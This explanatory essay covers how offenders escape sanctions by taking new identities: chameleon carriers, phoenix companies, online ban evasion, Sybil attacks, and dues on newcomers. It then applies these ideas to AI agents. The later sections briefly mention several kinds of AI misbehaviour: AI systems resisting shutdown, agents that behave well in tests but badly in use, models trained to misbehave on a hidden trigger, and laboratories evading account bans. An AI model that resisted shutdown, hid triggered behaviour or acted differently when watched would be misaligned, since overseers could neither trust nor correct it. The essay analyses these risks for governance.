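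FMCSA's *Patterns of Safety Violations by Motor Carrier Management* (2014) extended these powers so that the agency can suspend or revoke a carrier's registration for letting someone with an egregious safety record exercise a controlling influence over it. Applicants must also disclose links with other carriers through ownership, control or family (Todd and Rice, *Chameleon Carriers*, 2026).

Todd and Rice, who are transport lawyers, describe enforcement so far as "essentially nonexistent", although the rules look strict. A company that keeps operating after an order to stop faces a fine of up to 29,980 dollars a day, or almost 900,000 dollars for 30 days. If the agency fined only one chameleon in a hundred this way, the expected fine for those 30 days would be about 9,000 dollars, which a busy trucking firm might be willing to risk. In 2012, GAO found that cases took a lot of staff time,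 that maximum fines were low, and that the agency could not stop carriers from obtaining several registration numbers. Investigators also had to collect evidence for both state and federal legal tests because it was unclear which one applied.

Screening carriers at registration takes fewer resources than proving a case later. FMCSA adopted GAO's method of looking for both a match and a motive, and has screened all new applicants since February 2016. FMCSA's *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* explains that applicants are harder to match than the companies GAO studied, because those companies were already operating and had left traces in business databases, while the agency has to judge applicants before they start.

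In May 2026, the government launched a new carrier registration system, Motus. U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) announced that Motus would vet carriers using data analysis and biometrics, such as face or fingerprint checks. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Unveils Motus to Modernize Carrier Registration*, the system can flag an application for an investigator if it shares an address, phone number or company official with another carrier. The existing register was unreliable. When the agency sent 2.2 million letters to registered users, 18% were undeliverable because of fraud, closures or other causes. NEFI's *FMCSA Implements Motus In Attempt To Stop Fraudulent Carriers* (2026) cites an agency estimate of several thousand suspicious registration numbers.

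In September 2026, the agency stopped enforcing some deadlines for carriers to update their records while it worked to stabilise Motus, and warned of fake websites imitating the system, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026). A register that matches companies by their details is less useful if those details are out of date.

Congress is considering further changes. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Kim Introduce SAFE Act to Crack Down on “Chameleon Carriers”* (2026) describes a bill that would require an automated tool for spotting suspicious applications. Staff would still make the final decisions, and applicants wrongly flagged by the tool could appeal. A House committee added a version to its highway bill in May. That amendment (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026) would also have GAO estimate how many chameleon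 carriers are on the roads at any given time, a number nobody knows. The deadline for extending federal highway programmes has moved to 11 December 2026, according to Obando's *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (2026). Another proposal, the REVOKE Act, would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain registration numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

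### Companies that shed debts and users who shed bans

A company's owners can also escape its creditors by moving the business into a new company, often for little or no payment, and leaving the debts in the old one. Regulators call this phoenix activity. It can be hard to distinguish from an honest rescue, in which someone pays a fair price for a failed business and saves some of the jobs. The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2018 that potentially illegal phoenix activity in Australia had cost businesses, employees and the government between 2.85 and 5.13 billion Australian dollars in the year to June 2016. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which failures were deliberate.

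The operators of a chameleon carrier change its name to escape its record with the regulator, whereas those behind a phoenix company may want to keep the old name, because customers were happy with the service, while leaving creditors with nobody to sue. British law therefore bars the recent directors of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation from running another business under the same or a similar name for five years without permission, except in limited circumstances. A director who breaks this rule becomes personally liable for the new company's debts. The rule would do little against chameleon carriers, because they change their names anyway.

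Unlike a company that reopens under a new name, someone banned from a website has no trucks to keep and usually no debts to avoid, so returning can be as simple as opening another account. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), Manoj Niverthi, Gaurav Verma and Srijan Kumar collected 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which a banned user had returned under a second name. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited and the way they wrote. Given one returning user and one other user soon after the new account appeared, a statistical model could identify the returning user about 85% of the time. But the pairs came from users whom Wikipedia had already caught, so people who changed their habits more thoroughly would be missing. The study therefore cannot show what share of banned users return or how many of them a model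 would find.

The same difficulty affects studies that find bans work well. *You Can't Stay Here* (Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2017) examined what happened after Reddit closed two forums for harassment in 2015. Many members' accounts went quiet, and those that stayed active on Reddit used at least 80% less hate speech. The drop in hate speech is good evidence that people who kept their names behaved better, but the silent accounts are harder to interpret because some of their owners may have carried on under new names.

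### Following the people and property behind a name

All the remedies for re-entry try to attach the record to something the offender needs to keep and would find harder to replace than a name. A trucking firm, for example, needs vehicles and drivers, and a restarted company usually needs the same managers and customers.

| Remedy | What the record follows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Listing owners and directors | The people named in a register | Someone may control a company without appearing in its papers |
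| Matching shared details | Addresses, phone numbers, vehicles, payment methods | It flags some honest newcomers and misses those who share nothing |
| Successor liability | The business, including its debts or safety record | Someone has to prove continuity, and the new firm may have nothing to pay with |
| Barring a person | An individual, in whatever company he joins | Others may run a company on his behalf |

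A list of directors is of little use if one person can appear on it under several names. In 2021, Australia began giving every company director a permanent identification number, partly to make phoenix activity easier to trace. Britain has required new directors to verify their identity since November 2025.

Successor liability makes a new company responsible for what the old one owed. A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its debts, since few people would otherwise buy anything from a failing firm. American courts make exceptions, for instance when the new company is a mere continuation of the old one or when the sale defrauded creditors. Merging two carriers' safety records applies the same idea to reputation. Where this works, the owner gains nothing by changing the name. In the earlier example, *q* would rise from 30% back to 60%, and honesty would again be the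 better choice.

Barring a person goes further, since it does not depend on finding a link between two companies. British courts can disqualify the director of a failed company from running any company for 2 to 15 years. The ban protects future creditors partly by removing the director's opportunity to harm them. A mistaken ban also does more harm, because an honest person loses a career and not just one business.

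Websites could bar people in the same way if they knew who their users were, but identifying everyone has drawbacks. South Korea made users of large websites verify their identities from 2007 until its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, proposes a compromise in which users prove who they are but appear in public under a lasting pseudonym. A ban would then follow the person without revealing their name to other users. The proposal rests on a theoretical model, and there is not yet evidence that it would work in practice.

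Companies that sell access to AI models already have to work out which accounts are connected. When three rival laboratories used resellers to get around Anthropic's bans, closing one account in a network of 20,000 would have removed only 0.005% of the network's capacity. Anthropic linked accounts through shared features, including payment methods and activity that rose and fell together. This let it act against whole networks, but the laboratories had already exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through the fraudulent accounts, an average of almost 700 per account. Anthropic could not take back the answers they had collected.

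## Cooperation when a new identity costs nothing

A ban costs a cheat only what he cannot recover by returning under another name. If he does return,

loss from exclusion = value of the old identity − value of a new one + cost of getting it.

The value of an identity is what its owner expects to earn under it from now on. If he is excluded and a new identity would cost more than it would earn him, he doesn't return, and he loses the whole value of the old one. The table shows this calculation for an online seller who expects to earn another 5,000 dollars under his present name.

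| Situation | Value of a new identity | Cost of getting it | Loss from exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers treat newcomers like veterans, and names are free | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyers treat newcomers like veterans, but the site asks for a phone number | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Newcomers earn 1,000 dollars less before buyers trust them | 4,000 | 0.30 | 1,000.30 |
| The seller cannot get a new identity | – | – | 5,000 |

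In the first two rows, a fraud worth one dollar would leave him better off even if the site caught him every time.

The Jerusalem Post reports that some services sell throwaway phone numbers for passing a site's text-message check, typically for less than 30 US cents each. A University of Cambridge website now tracks these prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average was 26 cents in the United States and 4.93 dollars in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. Neither price would deter someone who expected to gain 300 dollars from a fraud, so most of the deterrence has to come from how others treat newcomers.

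### A market of strangers who can change their names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much cooperation can survive when anyone can change names for free. In their model, players pair up at random each round and choose whether to cooperate with their partner or defect (cheat them).

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
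| You cooperate | You earn 1 | You earn −1 |
| You defect | You earn 2 | You earn 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If everyone cooperates, each player earns an average of 1 per round, and if everyone defects, they earn nothing. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. With α = 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average and doesn't know which round will be the last. Everyone can see what each name has done in the past, but not who is behind it.

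If names are permanent, the group can punish individuals. Under one such rule, everyone cooperates except against a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 immediately. If he is still in the game in the next round, his partner defects and he earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. When a share α = 0.1 of players leaves each round, he has a 90% chance of staying, so his expected loss is 1.8, which is more than he gained. The rule works as long as no more than half of the players leave each round.

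If players can change names freely, the same rule fails. The cheat takes a new name, and his next partner cooperates because she cannot tell him from a real newcomer. He can earn 2 in every round by cheating and changing his name each time. Everyone else has the same reason to cheat, and if everyone cheats, everyone earns nothing.

The group could instead punish everyone, so that a single defection by anybody makes all the players defect forever. A cheat can't escape by changing his name, because his next partner will defect against him anyway. This rule would keep everyone cooperating if nobody ever made a mistake, but people press the wrong key or lose their internet connection. In a group of 1,000 players who each make one mistake in 1,000 rounds on average, the chance of a round without a mistake is about 37%, and the chance of ten such rounds in a row is about 1 in 22,000. Friedman and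 Resnick add that if one malicious act could bring down the whole group, somebody would probably do it for fun.

A more forgiving group could go back to cooperating after a few rounds of punishment. But in a large group, somebody else's mistake would soon set off the next punishment anyway, so cheating would make little difference to a player's own future.

### Making newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to treat all newcomers worse for one round. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates but the veteran may defect, in which case the newcomer earns −1 and the veteran 2. Veterans cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers. A newcomer who follows these rules becomes a veteran in the next round. A cheat does best to return under a new name, but is then treated as a newcomer for another round.

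Dues waste some of the gains from cooperation, so the group should collect them only as often as it must. A random signal that everyone can see decides whether newcomers pay in a given round. Let *q* be the chance that they do. In a large group without mistakes, a veteran who cheats gains 1 and has a chance of 1 − α of still being in the game in the next round, as a newcomer. If that is a round in which newcomers pay, what he loses depends on whom he meets. With a chance of 1 − α he meets a veteran and earns −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. With a chance of α he meets another newcomer and earns 1, whereas as a veteran he would have collected 2, a loss of 1. The average of these losses is 2(1 − α) + α, or 2 − α. Cheating therefore does not pay if

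(1 − α) × (2 − α) × *q* ≥ 1,

so *q* has to be at least 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

Each time a veteran defects against a newcomer, the two earn 1 in total instead of 2. The chance that a given player is a veteran who has met a newcomer is α(1 − α). Multiplying this by the smallest workable *q* gives an average loss of α/(2 − α) per player per round, which leaves an average payoff of 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share of players leaving each round | Average stay, in rounds | Smallest chance of dues that deters cheating | Average payoff per round |
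|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 10 | 58% | 0.947 |
| 25% | 4 | 76% | 0.857 |

Players bear most of this loss in their first round. With α = 0.1, a newcomer earns about −0.05 on average in the first round and about 1.06 in each later round, since veterans sometimes collect dues from others. Over ten rounds, the average player earns 9.47 instead of 10. The loss per person is always between half a point and one point, so it matters much more in a group with high turnover than in one whose members stay for a long time.

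#### Why no other convention does much better

It seems unfair to mistreat newcomers who have done nothing wrong, so Friedman and Resnick looked for an alternative. They proved that no alternative works much better in a large group. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For any α below 0.3, no equilibrium reaches an average payoff even slightly above 1 − α/(2 − α), provided that each player's mistakes are rare enough and the group is large enough relative to the error rate. They call 1 − α/(2 − α) the stable value of the game. With permanent names, the stable value is 1.

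The proof first establishes that veterans must on average do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again under a new identity. It then shows that the most efficient way to create this gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because each defection takes 2 from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, a net loss of 1. If two newcomers had to defect against each other instead, they would lose 2 between them and no veteran would gain. In this model, limiting newcomers to low-value deals is therefore less efficient than having them transfer something to veterans.

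Small groups can do better than the theorem's limit by waiving dues after any round in which nobody broke the rules by defecting. A player who cheats and returns under a new identity still faces dues, because his own defection brought them back. In a group of 20 players who each make one mistake in 1,000 rounds, 98% of rounds would pass without a mistake, so newcomers would usually face no dues. In a group of 10,000, almost every round would include a mistake, so dues would rarely be waived.

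If turnover is high enough, one round of dues could not deter cheating even if every newcomer who met a veteran paid. The smallest workable *q* reaches 100% when (1 − α)(2 − α) = 1, at α ≈ 0.38, or an average stay of about 2.6 rounds. At α = 0.4, *q* would have to be 104%. Friedman and Resnick's proofs cover only values of α below 0.3, so this calculation goes beyond them. It suggests that a market would need some other protection against an operator who planned to make only two or three deals before leaving for good.

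#### Dues in practice

Dues usually take the form of worse terms for newcomers, and rarely of open cheating. Friedman and Resnick describe how people trading cards for the game Magic online expected a trader with no reputation to send his cards first. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. The 8% less that buyers would pay for postcards from an unfamiliar seller is also a form of dues. Some reputation software imposes dues too. Sporas, an example given in Prost's *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), starts every newcomer at the lowest possible score so that nobody can gain by changing names.

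Suspicion of newcomers can also do damage that the model leaves out. Friedman and Resnick retell the case of an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. For months, its members exchanged messages with a girl who said she was 15, until they found out she had deceived them. Many parents then stopped posting. The rest agreed to give a coordinator information proving they had premature babies, and some newcomers found the atmosphere off-putting.

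### Experiments in which people can change names

The theory assumes that people treat newcomers just badly enough to deter cheating. Experiments can test whether they do. Yamagishi and Matsuda (2003), in *The Role of Reputation in Open and Closed Groups*, studied online trading in which sellers knew more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Anonymous traders exchanged only goods of the lowest quality. Information about other traders' past behaviour reduced this problem moderately when identities were permanent, but helped much less when traders could change identities freely.

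Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, had 288 students in Bonn trade for 20 rounds. In each round, a buyer and a seller both started with 10 units. The buyer could send the seller any part of his 10, the experimenter tripled it, and the seller decided how much to send back. In two of the three versions, the buyer then gave the seller a positive, neutral or negative rating, which later buyers could see. In one of these two, sellers could erase their ratings at no cost and appear as new. Real newcomers joined during the game, so buyers could not tell them from sellers who had erased their ratings.

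| Version | Average sent by buyers, out of 10 | Average return to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, permanent names | 7.04 | 61% |
| Ratings that sellers can erase | 6.00 | 36% |
| No ratings | 5.16 | 16% |

By both measures, letting sellers erase their ratings cancelled a little over half of the benefit of having ratings. Buyers sent nothing in 15% of rounds when ratings could be erased, compared with 8% when names were permanent. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only eight sessions of each version. There is fairly good evidence that permanent names increased trust and honesty, but weaker evidence that erasable ratings are better than none, particularly for how much buyers sent.

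Wibral's data also show why dues did not stop the cheating. When sellers could erase their ratings, buyers treated newcomers worse than when names were permanent, but still better than known cheats. They sent an average of 4.88 units to sellers who appeared as new, and only 3.29 to sellers with one more negative rating than positive. Because the amount sent was tripled, a seller with that record who meant to keep everything could collect almost 5 units more by erasing it, and 86% of sellers in that position did. Sellers fell roughly into two groups: those who kept their names and shared more with buyers, and those who cheated and started again several times. The cheats earned more when ratings could be erased.

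The experiment's results suggest that buyers deciding individually may be too generous to newcomers. Such generosity is a small risk for the buyer, but it also makes it more attractive for sellers to cheat other buyers and return under a new identity. The results don't directly test Friedman and Resnick's theorem, because the experiment had a known last round, while the players in the theorem never know when they will leave.

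### Lending to borrowers with no names

Lenders face the same difficulty. *Credit and Anonymity* (Schneider and Taudien, 2024) models loans without collateral to people who use pseudonyms, as on some blockchains, where a shared digital ledger records each account's transactions but not its owner. A borrower receives goods now and promises to repay later, but if he defaults, he can open another account for free.

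Schneider and Taudien show that lending can always survive under these conditions. Lenders lend little to a new account, increase the limit as the borrower repays, and never lend again to an account that has defaulted. A borrower repays a large loan because, if he defaulted, he would have to open a new account and start again with small loans. Even honest new borrowers can't borrow much, just as newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model are treated worse at first even if they have never cheated.

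In the model, lenders sustain lending by refusing offers above the customary limit. If every lender and borrower thought only of their own deal, they would agree on the largest loan the borrower would be willing to repay. An established account would then be worth no more than a new one, borrowers would have no reason to protect it, and lending would collapse. The generous buyers in Wibral's experiment may have weakened the incentive to be honest in a similar way.

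Borrowers in this model also use only one account at a time, because finding a lender takes time and building up a second account would take time away from borrowing larger amounts on the first. That may not hold for someone who runs many AI agents, since each agent could approach a different lender at the same time.

### Entry fees and deposits

A group that charges for new identities can trust newcomers at once. In Friedman and Resnick's game, if players have a 10% chance of leaving after each round (α = 0.1), a cheat gains 1 but has a 90% chance of having to pay the fee again. A fee of 1.11 is enough to deter him if everyone values money equally. Since a player can expect to earn 10 over his stay, nearly everybody would be willing to pay it.

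The fee works much less well if some players are rich. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters 100 times less to rich players than to poor ones.

| Fee | What it costs a poor player, in game points | What it costs a rich player, in game points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.09 | The poor join, but the rich cheat in every round |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | The poor stay out, and the fee only just matches what a rich player gains by cheating |
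| 111 | 111 | 1.11 | The poor stay out, and the rich stop cheating |

A poor player can gain only 10 points in total, so any fee low enough for him to join is too low to keep a rich player honest. Friedman and Resnick expect that the best fee will often exclude some people and still be too low to deter the wealthiest from cheating. Distributing the fees among existing players would repay those who stay long enough, but some might stay only to collect the money, and people who expected to leave soon would not get their fee back.

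Schneider and Taudien are more optimistic about fees. They find that the best arrangement with paid accounts, in which an authority collects and redistributes the fees, allows larger loans than the best arrangement based on reputation, even for long-standing borrowers. But their borrowers all have the same preferences, so a single fee can suit everyone.

Makridis combines deterrence and decisions to join in a model of online abuse. A user weighs what he gains from abuse against the chance of getting caught and what he would then lose. As in the formula above, that loss is the gap in value between good standing and a newcomer's standing, plus the cost of a new identity. Stricter identity checks discourage some people from joining, but they also reduce abuse, which makes others more willing to join. The community grows if the second effect is larger.

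A deposit costs honest people less than a fee because they get it back when they leave. But somebody has to decide who has broken the rules and forfeits the money. Friedman and Resnick see this as a disadvantage on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities. Poor players may also be unable to raise the money, and mistakes become very expensive. A poor player who put down 111, made an honest mistake in 1% of rounds and forfeited the deposit each time would lose about 11 on average over ten rounds, more than the 10 he could hope to earn. A group could return part of the deposit after an honest mistake if it could tell mistakes from cheating.

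### One identity per person

A group can avoid both dues and fees if nobody can get a second name. Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a pseudonym that an intermediary issues to each person only once for a given field of activity, such as a site's auctions. People may still use ordinary names, but others treat anyone who does so as a cheat. Honest people therefore choose the once-in-a-lifetime kind, and the group can go back to punishing individuals. The problem with fees does not arise, because rich and poor players must both keep the same name for as long as they stay.

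The intermediary needs to know who has received an identifier, but not which one. Friedman and Resnick illustrate the method with carbon paper. Alice writes her chosen pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before, then signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, so Alice can take out a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. Computers can do the same with a blind signature.

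The intermediary can still guess that a new pseudonym is Alice's if it appears minutes after her application, so she should wait before using it. The breadth of the field each identifier covers matters more for privacy. One identifier for the whole internet would make a ban much harder to escape, but it would also connect everything a person did. Friedman and Resnick mention someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys, and a member of Alcoholics Anonymous, who would both want to keep parts of their lives separate. A separate identifier for each site would allow this, but a person banned from one site could start afresh on another.

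Even when each person has only one identifier, someone else may control it. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how this happened on Idena, a network launched in August 2019 that required users to prove periodically that they were unique humans. The checks did verify humans, but many of these people belonged to hidden pools. Some pools were cooperative, but most were controlled by "puppeteers", who at best paid the participants for taking the tests. By May 2022, the network was in crisis. Anyone banned from such a system could return by renting another person's identity.

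*The Price of Forgery*, a 2026 proposal, would rate these schemes by the dollar cost of forging an identity they accept. This is the cost of a new identity in the formula for the loss from exclusion. If it were 50 dollars, and a group treated newcomers like veterans, a ban would deter only frauds worth less than 50 dollars.

### One party with many identities

Dues also fail if someone can make a new name look like an old one. An operator with 100 accounts could have them trade with one another and leave good ratings, so it would always have a spare with an excellent record. Posing as several parties at once is called a Sybil attack.

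Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is to stop one computer from posing as several on a network without a central authority. Computers on such a network know one another only by the messages they exchange. Two computers can show that they are separate machines by doing something at the same time that a single machine could not, such as each solving a difficult puzzle within a minute. Computers that the network has already accepted can also vouch for them. Douceur proved four limits on these methods.

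| If the network | then |
|---|---|
| tests each identity's resources | an attacker with *r* times the resources of the weakest member can present *r* identities |
| does not test all identities simultaneously | one attacker can present any number of identities |
| accepts anyone for whom *k* accepted identities vouch | a group of attackers can create any number of identities if it has *k* members, or enough resources to pass for *k* |
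| accepts such vouching, but its *n* honest members do not coordinate when they test | even the weakest attacker can present about *n*/*k* identities |

If a puzzle is easy enough for an old laptop to solve, someone with 10,000 times the laptop's computing power can solve 10,000 such puzzles in the same time and present 10,000 identities. If members of the network test newcomers at different times, an attacker doesn't need the extra power, because one machine can take the tests one after another. In a network of 1,000 honest members where each newcomer needs 50 members to vouch for it, a single attacker with a weak machine could obtain 20 identities this way.

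Douceur concludes that such a network can rule out Sybil attacks only if all its members have nearly equal resources, test every identity simultaneously, and require more members to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest or faulty members. He considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. His results do not apply where a trusted authority issues identities, and they do not mean that every network will suffer an attack. They matter most in the open environments that *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes, where AI agents use public infrastructure with no central governing authority.

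Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied whether a reputation function can be sybilproof, meaning that nobody can improve their standing by creating fake accounts. According to Prost, they found that no symmetric function is sybilproof, but some asymmetric ones are. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, explains that a symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, so relabeling the accounts doesn't change the scores. An attacker can exploit this by creating a fake account for every real one and copying all the ratings among them. The fake copy of the most trusted account then has the same position in the pattern as the original, so it gets the same score.

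An asymmetric function avoids this by starting from accounts that the user already trusts. If trust can only pass along a chain of ratings from those accounts, none of an attacker's fakes can receive more trust than real users have given him, however highly he rates them. But two buyers who start from different accounts may see different scores for the same seller, and an honest newcomer whom nobody knows starts with no trust. The theorem also covers only inflating a score, so a sybilproof function does not stop a cheat from abandoning a bad score and starting again under a new identity.

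Splitting a deposit among several identities can also help an attacker protect it. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, examine blockchain systems that confiscate participants' deposits if they misbehave. An attacker with several identities might keep some of them out of an attack, or attack with several at once. Chitra and colleagues prove that, in their model, no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both.

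Limits on what each account may do have a similar weakness. Prost notes that they work only if identities cost something. If a market allows each new account one deal a day, worth up to 100 dollars, any one account poses little risk to customers. But an operator who can open 1,000 accounts at 30 cents each, or 300 dollars in total, can still put 100,000 dollars' worth of deals at risk on the first day.

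## Which part of an AI agent a sanction can reach

A market that bans a human trader for cheating usually punishes the person who decided to cheat and kept the money. With an AI agent, one party may decide to cheat and another may keep the money. Suppose the agent on the data market takes 300 dollars for work it never delivers. The market could act against the running copy that took the money, the name on the account, the agent's configuration, the model inside it, the operator, or the company that developed the model.

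| Target | What the sanction takes away | What survives it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy and its unfinished work | The name, the configuration and every other copy | Almost nobody |
| Name | Ratings, and the customers they bring | The configuration, which can run under a new name | The operator, up to what the name was worth |
| Configuration | Permission to trade with this mix of model, instructions, tools and memory | Any version with one part changed | The operator, who has to change a part |
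| Underlying model | Permission to trade with any agent built on it | Agents built on other models | The developer and every operator using the model |
| Operator | Money, or permission to trade through any agent | The agent, if someone else runs it | The operator |
| Developer | Money or sales | The agent, unless the developer changes or withdraws the model | The developer, and perhaps its customers |

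Banning a model mostly harms people who did nothing wrong. If 1,000 operators use the same model and five of them cheat, a ban punishes the 995 honest operators too, while the five can switch to another company's model. Hu and colleagues note that most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a ban on any of these could affect a large share of the market. A ban makes more sense when the model itself is at fault, for instance if every agent built on it leaks customers' passwords.

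It is also unclear which part of itself, if any, an AI system would act to protect. *Models differ in identity propensities* describes experiments with six ways of drawing the boundary of an AI's "self": one instance, the weights (the numbers that training produces), all the instances running at once, the family of successive versions, the character, or the model together with its memory, tools and social setting. According to *Persona self replication experiment*, an AI that treated a single instance as itself might try to keep the user talking. One that treated the weights as itself would lose nothing when the conversation ended.

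In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to reduce the risk that they would resist shutdown. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the promise can reduce this risk only if the weights are the unit that has the goals. A threat also has to target the unit that has the goals, because deleting one instance doesn't threaten a goal that a thousand other copies are still pursuing.

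### The name and the configuration

An agent's record of past behaviour is attached to its name, but its configuration determines what it does next. Hu and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. In "config-swap laundering", an operator puts a different model or different instructions behind a well-rated name. "Clean-slate laundering" means re-entry. "Fork laundering" means copying a trusted agent's behaviour and then altering the copy. The altered copy seems credible because it resembles the original.

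A swap can also happen without any intent to deceive, because AI companies often update the model behind a service without notice. Suppose an agent completes 990 jobs without a complaint. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model, and four of the next ten jobs fail. The agent's rating is still 99.6%, although it has failed 40% of its jobs since the switch.

Some agents also change while running. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a long-running agent into five layers: its original training, its later alignment training, its account of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. Tallam argues that such an agent is harder to govern when changes are fast and hard to reverse. A permanent identifier would not reveal such changes. Researchers have compared these identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, but Hu and colleagues reply that a modified aircraft needs new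 certification and shows physical traces of the work, while an operator can change an agent silently.

A market might be able to recognise an old configuration under a new name by the character of its writing. Many users have the impression that an unfamiliar text is typical of Claude, and Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, thinks they may be recognising a real character. This still needs testing with the labels and familiar phrases removed. Even a reliable test would be a poor basis for a blacklist, because different systems can share a character and a system's character can change. The market would risk turning away honest operators who use Claude, while a cheat could tell the agent to write differently.

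### The case against sanctioning agents at all

Hu and colleagues conclude from this gap, and from other differences between agents and people, that reputation cannot govern AI agents. They describe reputation as a loop in which people observe behaviour, record it and use the record to decide whom to trust, and the prospect of losing business then influences behaviour. They list eight conditions that the loop needs, and argue that agents built on language models do not meet them.

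| Condition | Why an agent fails it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A lasting identity | Any part can change behind the same name |
| Continuity of behaviour | Behaviour drifts, and a new prompt can transform it |
| Repeated dealings with the same party | A different configuration may turn up next time |
| Memory | An operator can wipe or edit the agent's memory |
| Observable behaviour | An agent may behave well in tests and badly in use |
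| Sensitivity to sanctions | A loss of reputation leaves no lasting mark on fixed weights |
| A costly identity | New copies and names cost almost nothing |
| Learning from what happens to others | Each instance works within its own context |

They trace all eight conditions to the human body, which persists, suffers and is hard to duplicate. They compare an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has distinct identity states with gaps in memory between them. They argue that responsibility is harder to assign to an agent because it lacks even a shared body. For people with the disorder, courts have never settled whether to hold the whole person responsible or only the identity state that acted.

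Hu and colleagues also think rating agents does harm. People may give riskier work to agents with good scores, and a score that nobody is responsible for can draw blame away from operators, whom the law could regulate. They want to replace ratings and punishment after an agent's work with constraints and monitoring before and during it.

#### Does the sanctioned party need a body?

Companies have no bodies, yet reputation affects what they do. Hu and colleagues answer that a company has people behind it: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose jobs. They are right, but an agent also has an identifiable operator behind it.

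Swapping an agent's model makes its rating a worse signal of how it will perform, but the rating can still work as a sanction because the operator loses money when the agent's name is damaged. Suppose the operator saves 300 dollars by using a cheaper model before complaints destroy a name worth 5,000 dollars. The operator has lost 4,700 dollars on the swap, whether or not anything inside the agent registered the loss.

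This protection fails if the operator was about to leave the market anyway, or if the name's good record was easy to build. In what Hu and colleagues call "speed washing", an agent completes many small jobs within hours to earn a good record, then uses it to cheat in one valuable deal. A thousand honest one-dollar jobs could earn the record needed for a 5,000-dollar theft. The market could make this harder by giving more weight to larger past deals.

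#### Shifting personas

The evidence that agents behave inconsistently is stronger. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which giving a model a persona made its output up to six times more toxic, and in which models drifted from their usual character about seven times faster in philosophical or therapy-like conversations. They also cite a proof that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it.

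The proof shows what behavior the right prompt can bring out, but not how often ordinary customers will see that behavior. If an agent has served 1,000 ordinary customers well and its configuration hasn't changed, that record is useful to the next ordinary customer. The record is much less informative about how the agent would respond to an attacker, and it could be misleading if someone had trained the agent to behave well until a particular trigger appeared.

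Hu and colleagues acknowledge that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of AI agents, succeeded with persistent identities, stable configurations and no attackers. They say this confirms that open markets, which lack these conditions, cannot rely on reputation. But a market may be able to create some of them. One of their own proposals, "configuration binding", would cryptographically tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggered a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Ratings would then at least describe the agent's current configuration.

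#### Free copies and deposits

Hu and colleagues claim more about easily replaced identities than their sources prove. They cite Friedman and Resnick as finding that cooperation collapses when pseudonyms are free, but in that model much of it is preserved by dues, the poor treatment newcomers must accept at first. Hu and colleagues mention dues elsewhere in the paper, but they also say that punishing all newcomers would destroy the market, which doesn't happen in the model. Their pessimism is better founded where agents leave after a few deals or one operator runs many accounts.

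They also state that no reputation system for agents can resist fake accounts, although the proof they cite does not rule out asymmetric systems. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that a later impossibility result no longer holds under stricter definitions of what an attacker gains.

Hu and colleagues grant that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation and does nothing about changeable parts, shifting personas or detachable memory. The objection is right about prediction, because a deposit doesn't tell a buyer how the agent will behave, but it matters much less for deterrence. If the market catches half of all 300-dollar frauds, a deposit above 600 dollars makes cheating unprofitable for the operator, whichever model or persona commits the fraud.

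The deposit has to grow with the amount at risk. If 1,000 copies of an agent trade under one name and each cheats a buyer out of 300 dollars at the same moment, the operator collects 300,000 dollars and forfeits a deposit of 600 dollars. The market would need either a much larger deposit or a limit on how much business one deposit can cover.

### Four purposes of punishment

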